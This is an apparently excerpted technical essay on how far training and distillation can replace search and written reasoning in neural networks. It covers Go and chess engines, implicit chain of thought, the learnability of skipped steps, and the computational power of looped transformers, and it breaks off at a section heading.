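Here N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, p is the probability that the network gives the move, and c and w are fixed weights. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, the second for moves that the search has tried less often, and the third for moves that the network rates highly. The third term shrinks as n grows, so the network matters less as the search gathers results for the move. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

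Anthony and colleagues first tested distillation by itself. They trained a network with 13 convolutional layers to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without help from a network. After training on 400,000 positions, the network, using one pass per move, won 87 of 162 games against the search.

It probably did this without choosing the same moves. An earlier version, trained on a quarter of the data, failed to predict the search's move 48% of the time but was only 120 Elo points weaker. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent can expect to win about 75% of the time.) Some disagreements matter more than others. When the network learned to predict how the search divided its simulations among all the moves, instead of only which move it chose, its error rate hardly changed but its rating rose by about 50 points.

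The search that the network had matched was fairly weak, though. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the search alone. Networks from later in training comfortably beat earlier searches.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The program started from random play and trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. DeepMind then held a tournament, with five seconds per move for the programs that searched:

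| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, this means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But with one pass per move, the network was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, a program from two years earlier that ran its search on 176 graphics processors. The network could expect to win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan.

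*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) suggests from this gap that better training of policy networks cannot easily replace search. That may be right, but the gap does not show that the network lacks serial depth, because search increases the total amount of computation as well as the length of the longest chain. The network might also have had too few parameters or needed more training. Small errors also add up over a game, as they do over the levels of a question tree.

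In Go, a ladder is a sequence of forced moves that can cross the whole board, and whether it succeeds may depend on a stone far from where it starts. Human beginners learn ladders early, but according to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. We would expect this delay if long chains of moves are hard for a network to learn, although AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders.

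Search seems to stay useful as networks improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that KataGo, an open-source Go program, played like a weak professional without search. Searching with 8 simulations per move added about 325 rating points. With 512 simulations the gain was about 1,762 points, which put KataGo more than 600 points above the best human player. Between those two settings, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 240 points. The gains were similar for weaker and stronger versions of the network.

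### Searchless chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil the chess engine Stockfish 16 into a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years to compute without parallel processing.

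The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, it runs one forward pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted estimate. These passes can run in parallel, so they add a lot of width but hardly any serial depth.

In blitz games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training data, scored 2,713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transformer's lower rating against programs: people resign lost positions, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They call the higher rating grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster"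 because the label is based on online play, and nobody has tested these networks in games with classical time limits.

Some of the transformer's failures have nothing to do with depth. Its input is only the current position, so it cannot detect that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game, because every forced win had a value of 100% in the training data. It might start on a mate in three, switch to a mate in five on the next move, and never complete either. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all looked almost certain to win, so the Lichess ratings include some help from search. A chess master also noticed occasional tactical mistakes in the transformer's games, and these are more likely to reflect a lack of look-ahead.

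Ruoss and colleagues also trained small transformers with equal parameter counts but different numbers of layers. Accuracy on chess puzzles was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Either the additional serial depth did not help, or the deeper networks lost as much from being narrower as they gained from having more layers.

Other researchers have since improved on these results. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a similar network on Stockfish 17's choices and reports that the network could combine what it had learned in positions unlike its training data. The strongest published single-pass play comes from a network for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this network, a 191-million-parameter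 transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. It learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move.

| Network | One pass per position | One pass per legal move | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Not rated | 2,299 | Not rated |
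| Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | Not rated |

The Chessformer figures come from a separate tournament, which also fixed the rating of the network from Ruoss and colleagues at 2,299. Chessformer beat that network with one pass per position and about 1/56 of the computation per move. It also finished 278 points above a Leela convolutional network with slightly more parameters. Much of that gain probably came from an architecture better suited to the board, so a better architecture can recover some of the strength that seems lost by giving up search.

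### Finding longer checkmates

Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate. The network chose each move in one pass, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the mate:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Part of the drop occurs because longer mates require more correct moves. But individual moves also seem to get harder when the mate is further away. If we assume that the right first move in a mate in five leads to a mate in four of typical difficulty, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time, compared with about 94% for a mate in three.

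Limited depth could cause this decline, but it is probably not the only cause. When the network failed, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so it was often close to the solution. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself without search. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy on mates in four had risen to about 81% with no added layers.

The same kind of training added at most about 17 Elo points in full games. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved the most puzzles but lost about 260 points. Puzzles are a poor guide to overall playing strength, though they can isolate look-ahead better than full games.

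### How much search can training replace?

Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex with AlphaZero's method and tested some of them with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, increasing the training compute tenfold let a player use about 15 times less compute during play without getting weaker. This held until the search was down to one position.

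Whether the extra training is worth it depends on how often the network will play. Suppose that training costs $1,000 and search costs one cent per game. Ten times as much training costs $10,000 and reduces the cost of search to a fifteenth of a cent. The two options cost the same after n games, where

1,000 + 0.01n = 10,000 + 0.01n/15.

This gives n ≈ 964,000. Keeping the search is cheaper for 100,000 games, at $2,000 instead of about $10,067, while the longer training is cheaper for ten million, at about $16,667 instead of $101,000. By the same reasoning, a question that comes up only once is not worth distilling for its own sake. But iterated amplification may use the distilled model thousands of times in the next tree, which makes the training cost easier to justify.

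At Jones's rate, reducing compute during play by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training compute. Some of the training compute went into larger networks, with up to eight layers, so his results do not show that a network of fixed depth can replace this much search. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, also multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

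Training compute can be traded for inference compute outside games too. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, surveyed several techniques for the research organisation Epoch AI, including chain of thought and pruning, which removes parts of a trained network so that it takes less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, the tradeoff works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, with diminishing returns beyond that.

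For language models, the one comparison close to Jones's is in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It uses GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one model needed 111,300 tokens, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. This is close to the factor of 15 for Hex, but a smaller model's tokens take less compute to generate. If the developers split the training compute between parameters and data in the usual way, the smaller model had about a third as many parameters, and its answers took only about 4.5 times as much compute. A token count also doesn't distinguish one long chain of reasoning from many short ones, so we can't tell from it how much serial depth the extra training replaced.

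Recent chess results show that more search eventually stops making up for a weaker network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one engine was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from the same engine reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, about 240 points below the original engine with 10,000.

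### Looking ahead inside a network

A policy network might play well by recognizing patterns in the current position or by working through some future moves inside its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of the latter in a Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They chose tactical puzzles that had one best line of play and were hard to judge without considering later moves.

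*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes two of their tests. The first, activation patching, replaced the network's internal values at one square with values from a different position and measured how the probability of the correct move changed. Patching the squares where pieces would land on later moves had an unusually large effect. The second test zeroed a single attention weight that carried information between two squares, which also greatly changed the probability of the correct move.

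These tests are good evidence that the network uses information about later moves to choose the next one. But Jenner and colleagues did not identify the exact method, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a Leela network could process information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot with the position. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the Leela network used in the checkmate tests has 15 layers. A network of that depth could use about two layers for each of seven moves, if it worked through them in order.

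A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead, and Miłosz and colleagues describe how this happens in a smaller Leela network. Its middle layers often found the winning move in a puzzle, but the final layer ranked a safer one higher. Adding layers would not necessarily fix such mistakes.

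Recurrent networks can plan further ahead because they carry their internal state from one move to the next. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network for a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The network's internal state contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance and causally influenced them. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more rounds of computation before it had to push a box. They found that training encouraged this habit.

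*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network plans. Some of the network's internal state records which way to push a box from each square. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It can also erase the last few moves of a path by sending negative values back along it, so that another path can replace them. Because each extension builds on the previous one, a longer plan can require more rounds of computation. The Sokoban network can get extra rounds by moving in circles, but a chess network that must choose its move in a single pass is limited to the computation in that pass.

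## What is lost when language models are trained to skip their reasoning steps?

Unlike a chess network, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Developers can then train it to answer directly, using either written reasoning or the answers that such reasoning produced. Researchers call the result implicit chain of thought.

There are two main ways to train a model to skip its reasoning steps. Developers can train it only on the final answers from a slower procedure, as in the distillation step of iterated amplification. Or they can start with a model that writes out every step and gradually remove the steps, as Tsilivis and colleagues did with simple automata.

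A model trained to skip its reasoning steps usually becomes less accurate on problems that need many steps. This can happen either because no setting of the weights computes the answer in the available layers (a failure of representability) or because such a setting exists but training does not find it (a failure of learnability). The accuracy score alone does not show which failure occurred.

### Training on final answers

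Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the first method on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They ran a slow procedure on questions without using the correct answers, and kept only the results that stayed the same when they repeated the procedure or reworded the input. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to give those results directly.

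The slow procedures differed in how much reasoning they involved. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering it. In System 2 Attention, it first rewrites the question to leave out biased or irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge is a small question tree for judging which of two replies is better. The model lists criteria, scores the replies on each criterion separately, and averages the scores.

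| Slow procedure | Task | Direct answer | Slow procedure's answer | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of some words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention | Trivia questions that include a biased opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with people about the better reply | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
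| Chain of thought | School math problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

In three of the five rows, the distilled model beat the procedure it learned from, partly because the training data was filtered. For Branch-Solve-Merge, Yu and colleagues kept a verdict only if it survived swapping the order of the two replies. Training the model to answer directly also helped, since training on its own filtered direct answers alone raised its last-letter score to 69.5%. Distillation also reduced the tokens needed per verdict from more than 2,000 with Branch-Solve-Merge to four.

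The procedures that distilled well all have only two or three calls that must happen in order. The chain of thought for the math problems averaged 270 tokens, and distillation preserved none of its benefit. But the model had only 7,461 training problems, and 43% of the answers it learned from were wrong, so this failure doesn't show that the math was too deep for one pass.

### Removing the steps gradually

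Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) developed the second method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. In their multiplication task, the model writes every number backwards. To multiply 12 by 34, it first learns to write 8 4 + 0 6 3, which stands for 48 + 360, and then the answer, 8 0 4. Next it trains on transcripts that lack the first 8, then on transcripts that also lack the 4, and so on until only the answer is left.

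They applied this to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Accuracy with written working | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of written reasoning because most of the work can be done in parallel. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 single-digit products, none of which depends on another. The model also runs a new forward pass for each digit of the answer, but the digits it has already written don't include the carries, so it still has to compute those internally.

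The training was fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens of working per pass through the training data, and training failed when they removed 16. They also had to reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks recent updates, each time they removed more tokens. Training worked much worse when they removed the last steps first instead of the earliest ones. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, which leaves the model only a few positions to compute them in. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed.

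On GSM8K, the gradual method recovered only part of the accuracy that written steps had provided. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 68% with written steps, 38% after training on answers only, and 51% after gradual removal. Phi-3 3.8B scored 74%, 28% and 31% under the same three conditions.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that one pass was too shallow for the math problems that Yu and colleagues used. GPT-2 Small scored 13% on GSM8K after Deng and colleagues trained it on answers only, while the distilled model with 70 billion parameters scored 7%. Deng and colleagues had about 378,000 training problems, some 50 times as many as Yu and colleagues. The larger model is much deeper and wider than GPT-2 Small, so 7% cannot be the most that its layers allow.

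GPT-2 Small could not learn to skip all the written steps when multiplying 11-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity. But they also cite Shen and others, who taught the same model to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training it on a mix of shorter and longer problems. If the two tasks are comparable, the model's 12 layers are enough for 11 digits too, and the gradual training method failed to find the right weights.

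### Two layers that can multiply

A follow-up separates the two causes more cleanly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It got every test problem right when the reasoning steps were removed gradually during training. When trained only on answers, both this model and a 12-layer one got about 1% right.

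A lack of layers cannot explain this failure, because the first result proves that suitable weights exist for a two-layer model. A 12-layer model could do the same computation in two layers and pass the result through the other ten. Complexity theory also supports this, since multiplication is in TC0.

Bai and colleagues then looked at where training on answers got stuck. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits. To find digit k of the answer, add up every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, then add the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of this total is digit k, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

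- Digit 0 is 2 × 4 = 8, with nothing to carry.
- Digit 1 comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Digit 2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

In a four-digit multiplication problem, the first two digits of the answer and the last one are fairly easy to predict, and the network learned them first. It eventually learned the next one as well, but it never learned the four middle digits, which depend on many products at once. About 81% of its individual digits were right, but almost none of its complete answers were.

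Once the network trained by gradual removal had read digits from both factors, its first layer multiplied particular pairs of digits at each position and stored the products there. When the network later wrote a digit of the answer, its second layer collected the products needed for that digit.

Bai and colleagues also taught the two-layer network to multiply without showing it any written steps. While it learned to write the answer, they trained two of its attention heads to predict the running total for each digit, and accuracy rose to 99%. The fix is specific to multiplication because someone has to know that the running total is the useful quantity. But in iterated amplification, the tree already produces subanswers, so developers could use them as extra training targets instead of discarding them.

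*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this account of the difficulty, arguing that multiplication seems to require information from distant positions only because we write numbers in a line. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But that network repeats a local operation, which gives it sequential steps that a single forward pass does not have. The result shows that a good layout makes multiplication easier to learn, but not how to distil it into one pass.

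### Why training cannot find a skipped step

Parity, telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones, is the simplest example of a function that is easy to compute but hard to learn. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that Kim and Suzuki studied, in which the network must learn which bits matter.

In one example task, the input is 16 bits, each written as 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of bits 2, 4, 6 and 8. Knowing bits 2, 4 and 6 doesn't help predict the answer, because bit 8 is equally likely to keep or flip the sign of their product. The same is true of any other three bits. A network that has found three of the four relevant bits therefore predicts no better than one that has found none, so training gives it almost no signal that it is getting closer.

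Written steps remove this difficulty because each step depends on only two earlier values. The network can write the product of bits 2 and 4, then the product of bits 6 and 8, and then multiply the two results.

Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each weight. Let m be the number of earlier positions the network can attend to, r the number of values that jointly determine the next token, and n the number of training examples. For an attention weight on a relevant position, the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/mʳ. Random variation between examples adds noise of roughly 1/(m√n). The signal stands out only if it is larger than the noise, which requires n to grow as

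m^(2(r−1)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. If m is 16, this is 256 for a step that combines two values and about 17 million for one that combines four. (The theorem gives growth rates, so these are not exact counts.) In a tree that multiplies values in pairs, skipping one level raises r from 2 to 4, and skipping two raises it to 8.

The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a feed-forward block designed for parity. The limit it proves applies only to learning from gradients. An ordinary program could find which bits matter from a few dozen examples by solving a set of linear equations.

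When Li and colleagues replaced a network's written reasoning steps with placeholder tokens, it needed up to 314,000 training steps to learn 16-bit parity. When they also trained the network so that the missing reasoning steps could be read from its internal vectors at those tokens, it needed at most 33,400. This is a small test, since there are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits and a network could have seen them all.

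A second experiment, closer to ordinary language, uses short stories that hide a network of true-or-false statements, with 3 to 10 steps of reasoning. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, scored 100% with written steps, 77.9% with placeholders, and 95.0% with placeholders and the extra target. The placeholders were the same for every question, so like pause tokens they added no serial depth. Since the extra target recovered 17 of the 22 points lost, at least that much of the loss was due to training rather than a lack of layers.

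Skipping steps does less harm when the question hints at the answer. A model can learn to connect "Louvre" with "Europe" without going through Paris and France. Li and colleagues looked for groups of words that predict the answer together but not separately, and found that such groups mattered more in math problems than in common-sense questions. This fits the usual pattern that implicit reasoning works better for common sense than for math. But the measurement is rough because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a small dataset also contains accidental correlations.

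### Students that do not match their teachers

In distillation, a student model may learn poorly from a fully trained teacher. In *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute the parity of six bits in a 100-bit input. The teacher had the same number of layers as the student but was up to 500 times as wide. Some students learned only from the finished teacher, while others learned first from a copy saved partway through the teacher's training.

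The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps and then rose sharply. A student that first learned from a copy saved in the middle of this rise reached 100% accuracy. Copies from just before or just after the rise did not help, even though the later one was more accurate. During the rise, the teacher's answers are slightly biased towards the value of each relevant bit, which helps the student learn which bits are relevant. This bias disappears once the teacher has mastered the task.

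Panigrahi and colleagues prove that when only k of d bits matter, learning from the finished teacher takes at least on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples. With one well-chosen intermediate copy of the teacher, about 2ᵏd² examples are enough for a fixed error rate. For 100 bits, six of them relevant, that means 10 billion examples without the intermediate copy and 640,000 with it, again ignoring constant factors. In iterated amplification, a new model that learned only from the latest tree might have the same problem as a student of the finished teacher. Also training it on answers saved from earlier rounds might help.

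Students can also fail to copy a teacher of the same size. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed this with image classifiers by training a 20-layer network and then training a second network of the same design to copy its outputs. The teacher's own weights would have given the student a perfect match. Yet the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes.

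To find out why, they started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the student still settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%, so good weights existed, but training reached them only when it started nearby.

A student that copies its teacher poorly can still be a good model. In some of these experiments, the student classified new images more accurately than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not have done. Those distillations met the looser standard of answering as well as the teacher, and failed only the standard of exact agreement.

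### Combining facts without writing them down

Questions that combine several known facts are a natural test of what current models can do in one pass. To name the country where the architect of the Louvre Pyramid was born, a model has to identify the architect as I. M. Pei and then recall that he was born in China. Each fact is one hop, and Pei is the bridge between them.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on such questions with written reasoning switched off. How well they did depended on where the facts came from:

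| Where the facts were | Few hops | More hops |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's memory only | 37–64% at two hops | At most 12% from four hops |
| In the prompt, under invented names | At least 94% up to three hops | 29% for Kimi at six hops, and chance for the other two |
| In the prompt, under real names | Not listed here | 36–71% at six hops |

The models knew every fact in the first row but lacked a way to combine them. They also did badly on artificial networks of points. They could nearly always name a neighbour of the starting point, but they named a point two hops away only 9–40% of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same drop. These networks were harder than the chains of facts, possibly because each point can have several neighbours, so the model has to keep track of many routes.

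Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, suggests why facts in memory are hard to combine. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often identify the bridge correctly but that higher layers then fail to use it. This could happen if the second fact is stored in too early a layer. Suppose a model works out "I. M. Pei" at layer 30 but stores his birthplace in the weights of layer 15. By the time it has the name, the computation has already passed the layer that holds the birthplace. Attention can look up facts in the prompt at any layer, which may be why the models did better when the prompt contained the facts.

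If this is right, a model can chain together fewer remembered facts than its number of layers would suggest. To chain more, it would need a second copy of many facts in its later layers, or a way to run its earlier layers again.

Models may not resolve hops in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that each hop has its own stage in the network, with later hops in higher layers. A model might instead connect words in the question, such as "Louvre", directly with the final answer, "Europe". This shortcut could give the right answer without identifying the bridge, but it would fail on unfamiliar combinations.

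Ordinary training also does little to teach models multi-hop reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and tested them on about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says which of three others was born in the same year as each. It then asks for the birth year of one of those others. The transformers answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

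A lack of layers is unlikely to explain this, because Sanford and colleagues trained much smaller networks only on following hops, and those networks learned to follow four hops with four layers. Targeted training could therefore probably raise these scores.

### How to tell the two causes apart

If a distilled model fails on problems with more than 12 dependent steps, the obvious experiment, as with the prerequisite trees, is to add layers while keeping the data fixed. Each depth needs several runs because single runs are unreliable. If doubling the number of layers moves the point of failure from 12 steps to about 24, the original model probably had too few layers.

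If adding layers makes no difference, we learn much less. Going from two layers to 12 did not improve performance on four-digit multiplication, although two layers were enough for the task. Extra layers can also make good weights easier to find, so an improvement would not prove that the shallower model had been too shallow.

A second experiment is therefore needed, in which the number of layers stays the same and the training gets more help. Developers could remove written steps gradually, add the subanswers as training targets, or let the student learn from intermediate versions of its teacher. The two experiments together have four possible outcomes:

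| | Extra help in training works | Extra help makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **More layers work** | The original network had enough layers, and more of them made learning easier | The original network probably had too few layers |
| **More layers make no difference** | The original network had enough layers, and training failed to find the weights | Neither cause is ruled out |

If a network solves new problems correctly without written steps, then suitable weights exist, at least for problems of that kind and length. Repeated failures don't show that such weights don't exist, because a better training method might find them. For artificial tasks, researchers can sometimes learn more by building suitable weights by hand and starting training near them, much as Stanton and colleagues started training near their teacher's weights.

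Nobody can build such weights by hand for school math, but the two experiments could still help explain why Mistral 7B lost 17 points on GSM8K when it stopped writing its steps, which typically totaled only about 20 tokens. If a deeper version trained on the same 378,000 problems regained those points mainly on the problems with the longest chains, too few layers would be the likelier cause. If the original model regained them when trained with subanswers as extra targets, it already had enough layers.

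## What can looped layers compute in principle?

A network with too few layers for a problem could run the layers it has more than once. A looped transformer does this by turning the input tokens into vectors, passing them through a block of layers B, and feeding the results back into the same block, R times in all:

h(0) = embed(x),  h(r) = B(h(r − 1)) for r = 1, …, R.

The last position of h(R) then determines the next token. If B has 4 layers and R is 8, the vectors go through 32 layers in sequence, but the network has parameters for only 4 and writes no tokens along the way. Many designs also add a few layers before and after the loop, and these layers run only once.

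If R is the same for every input, the model is an ordinary transformer whose layers share weights, so one pass still solves only problems in TC0. The model can solve problems outside TC0 only if R grows with the length of the input. An ordinary transformer would need new layers with new weights to become deeper, but a looped one can reuse the same block.

The number of loops can grow slowly with input length. For an input of 1,024 tokens, a model that loops log₂ n times runs its block 10 times, while one that loops n times runs it 1,024 times. Doubling the input adds one loop to the first model and 1,024 to the second. A limit of 32 loops would hardly restrict the first model, which could still process inputs of about four billion tokens, but it would restrict the second to 32 tokens.

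### Logarithmically many loops

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops are enough for two problems that are probably outside TC0. One is deciding whether a finite automaton accepts a string, which includes multiplying permutations of five objects. The construction again merges neighbouring pieces in pairs. Earlier constructions used different weights for each input length, but this one uses the same weights for all lengths. The block therefore has to compute in each round which positions still hold results to merge, which it does by using attention to divide whole numbers.

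This bookkeeping takes extra layers. The block has 8 layers, and 9 more follow the last loop, so 1,024 symbols, which need 10 loops, take 10 × 8 + 9 = 89 layers in sequence. If every layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n symbols, or 45 for 1,024. By that formula, an ordinary 32-layer transformer can handle any string of up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, apparently without rounding up log₂ n.) Reading one symbol per loop would take at least 1,024 layers for 1,024 symbols, even with a one-layer block.

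The looped block needs only one layer if its weights can depend on the length of the list. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) shows how to multiply n permutations by looping one layer ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. For 1,024 even permutations of five objects, the paper's formulas give vectors of 51 numbers and a feed-forward network with 3,636 hidden units, nearly all of which store the 60 × 60 multiplication table. The paper also shows that a one-layer block can follow p hops in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, which is the number of layers Sanford and colleagues needed without looping.

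The other problem Merrill and Sabharwal solve is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route leads from one point to another. Their method also works when links are one-way, and that version of the problem is at least as hard as everything in L. The prompt contains a table with one entry for every pair of points. In each round, the model checks every triple (i, k, j). If it has already found routes from i to k and from k to j, it records a route from i to j. The maximum length of the routes it has found doubles each round.

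A table for 32 points fills 1,024 tokens. The construction needs 28 layers: 17 initial layers, 5 loops of a two-layer block, and 1 final layer. It also needs a padding token for every triple of points, or 32,768 in total. With 1,024 points, it needs only 38 layers but more than a billion padding tokens.

The number of loops probably can't grow much more slowly than this, because of the conjecture about rings of points that Sanford and colleagues relied on.

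Ten loops can also do more than ten written tokens. A model that writes about log n tokens remains in TC0, because a circuit can check every possible chain of tokens. A loop passes on a whole vector at every position, so there are far too many possibilities for a circuit to check.

### Adding padding

Padding adds width and looping adds depth, so a transformer with both is close to a full parallel computer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and about (log n)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. This class is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth can grow as (log n)ᵈ.

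| Number of loops | At 1,024 tokens | At about a million tokens | Problems that padded transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for example 8 | 8 | 8 | TC0 |
| log₂ n | 10 | 20 | TC1 |
| (log₂ n)² | 100 | 400 | TC2 |
| (log₂ n)³ | 1,000 | 8,000 | TC3 |
| n | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | All of these, and probably more |

The last two rows are almost the same at 1,024 tokens, so the difference between a fixed power of log n and n itself matters only for longer inputs.

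The classes TC0, TC1, TC2 and so on together make up NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a fixed power of log n steps. Few researchers believe that NC contains every problem in P. If it doesn't, then no fixed power of log n loops is enough to solve P-complete problems such as evaluating arbitrary circuits.

The proof starts from graph connectivity. A program with about log n bits of memory has only polynomially many states, which form a graph where each state links to the one that follows it. The program accepts its input exactly when a path leads from the starting state to an accepting one. A padded transformer that can find paths in log n loops can therefore run any such program, including the one that writes out the circuit for inputs of length n. Further loops then evaluate that circuit level by level.

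The padding can be very large, though. To check a statement about pairs of positions, such as "most pairs of positions hold the same letter", the model uses one padding token per pair, or about a million for a 1,024-token input. For a statement about triples, it uses about a billion.

The theorem also assumes saturated attention. Ordinary attention can approximate it at any given length, but the approximation breaks down as inputs get longer. With a fixed number of bits per number, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that (log n)ᵈ loops give ACᵈ, the corresponding class without majority gates. Computing the same functions with fixed precision requires at most a factor of log n more loops, because simple gates can compute a majority in about log n levels.

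### Replacing written steps with loops

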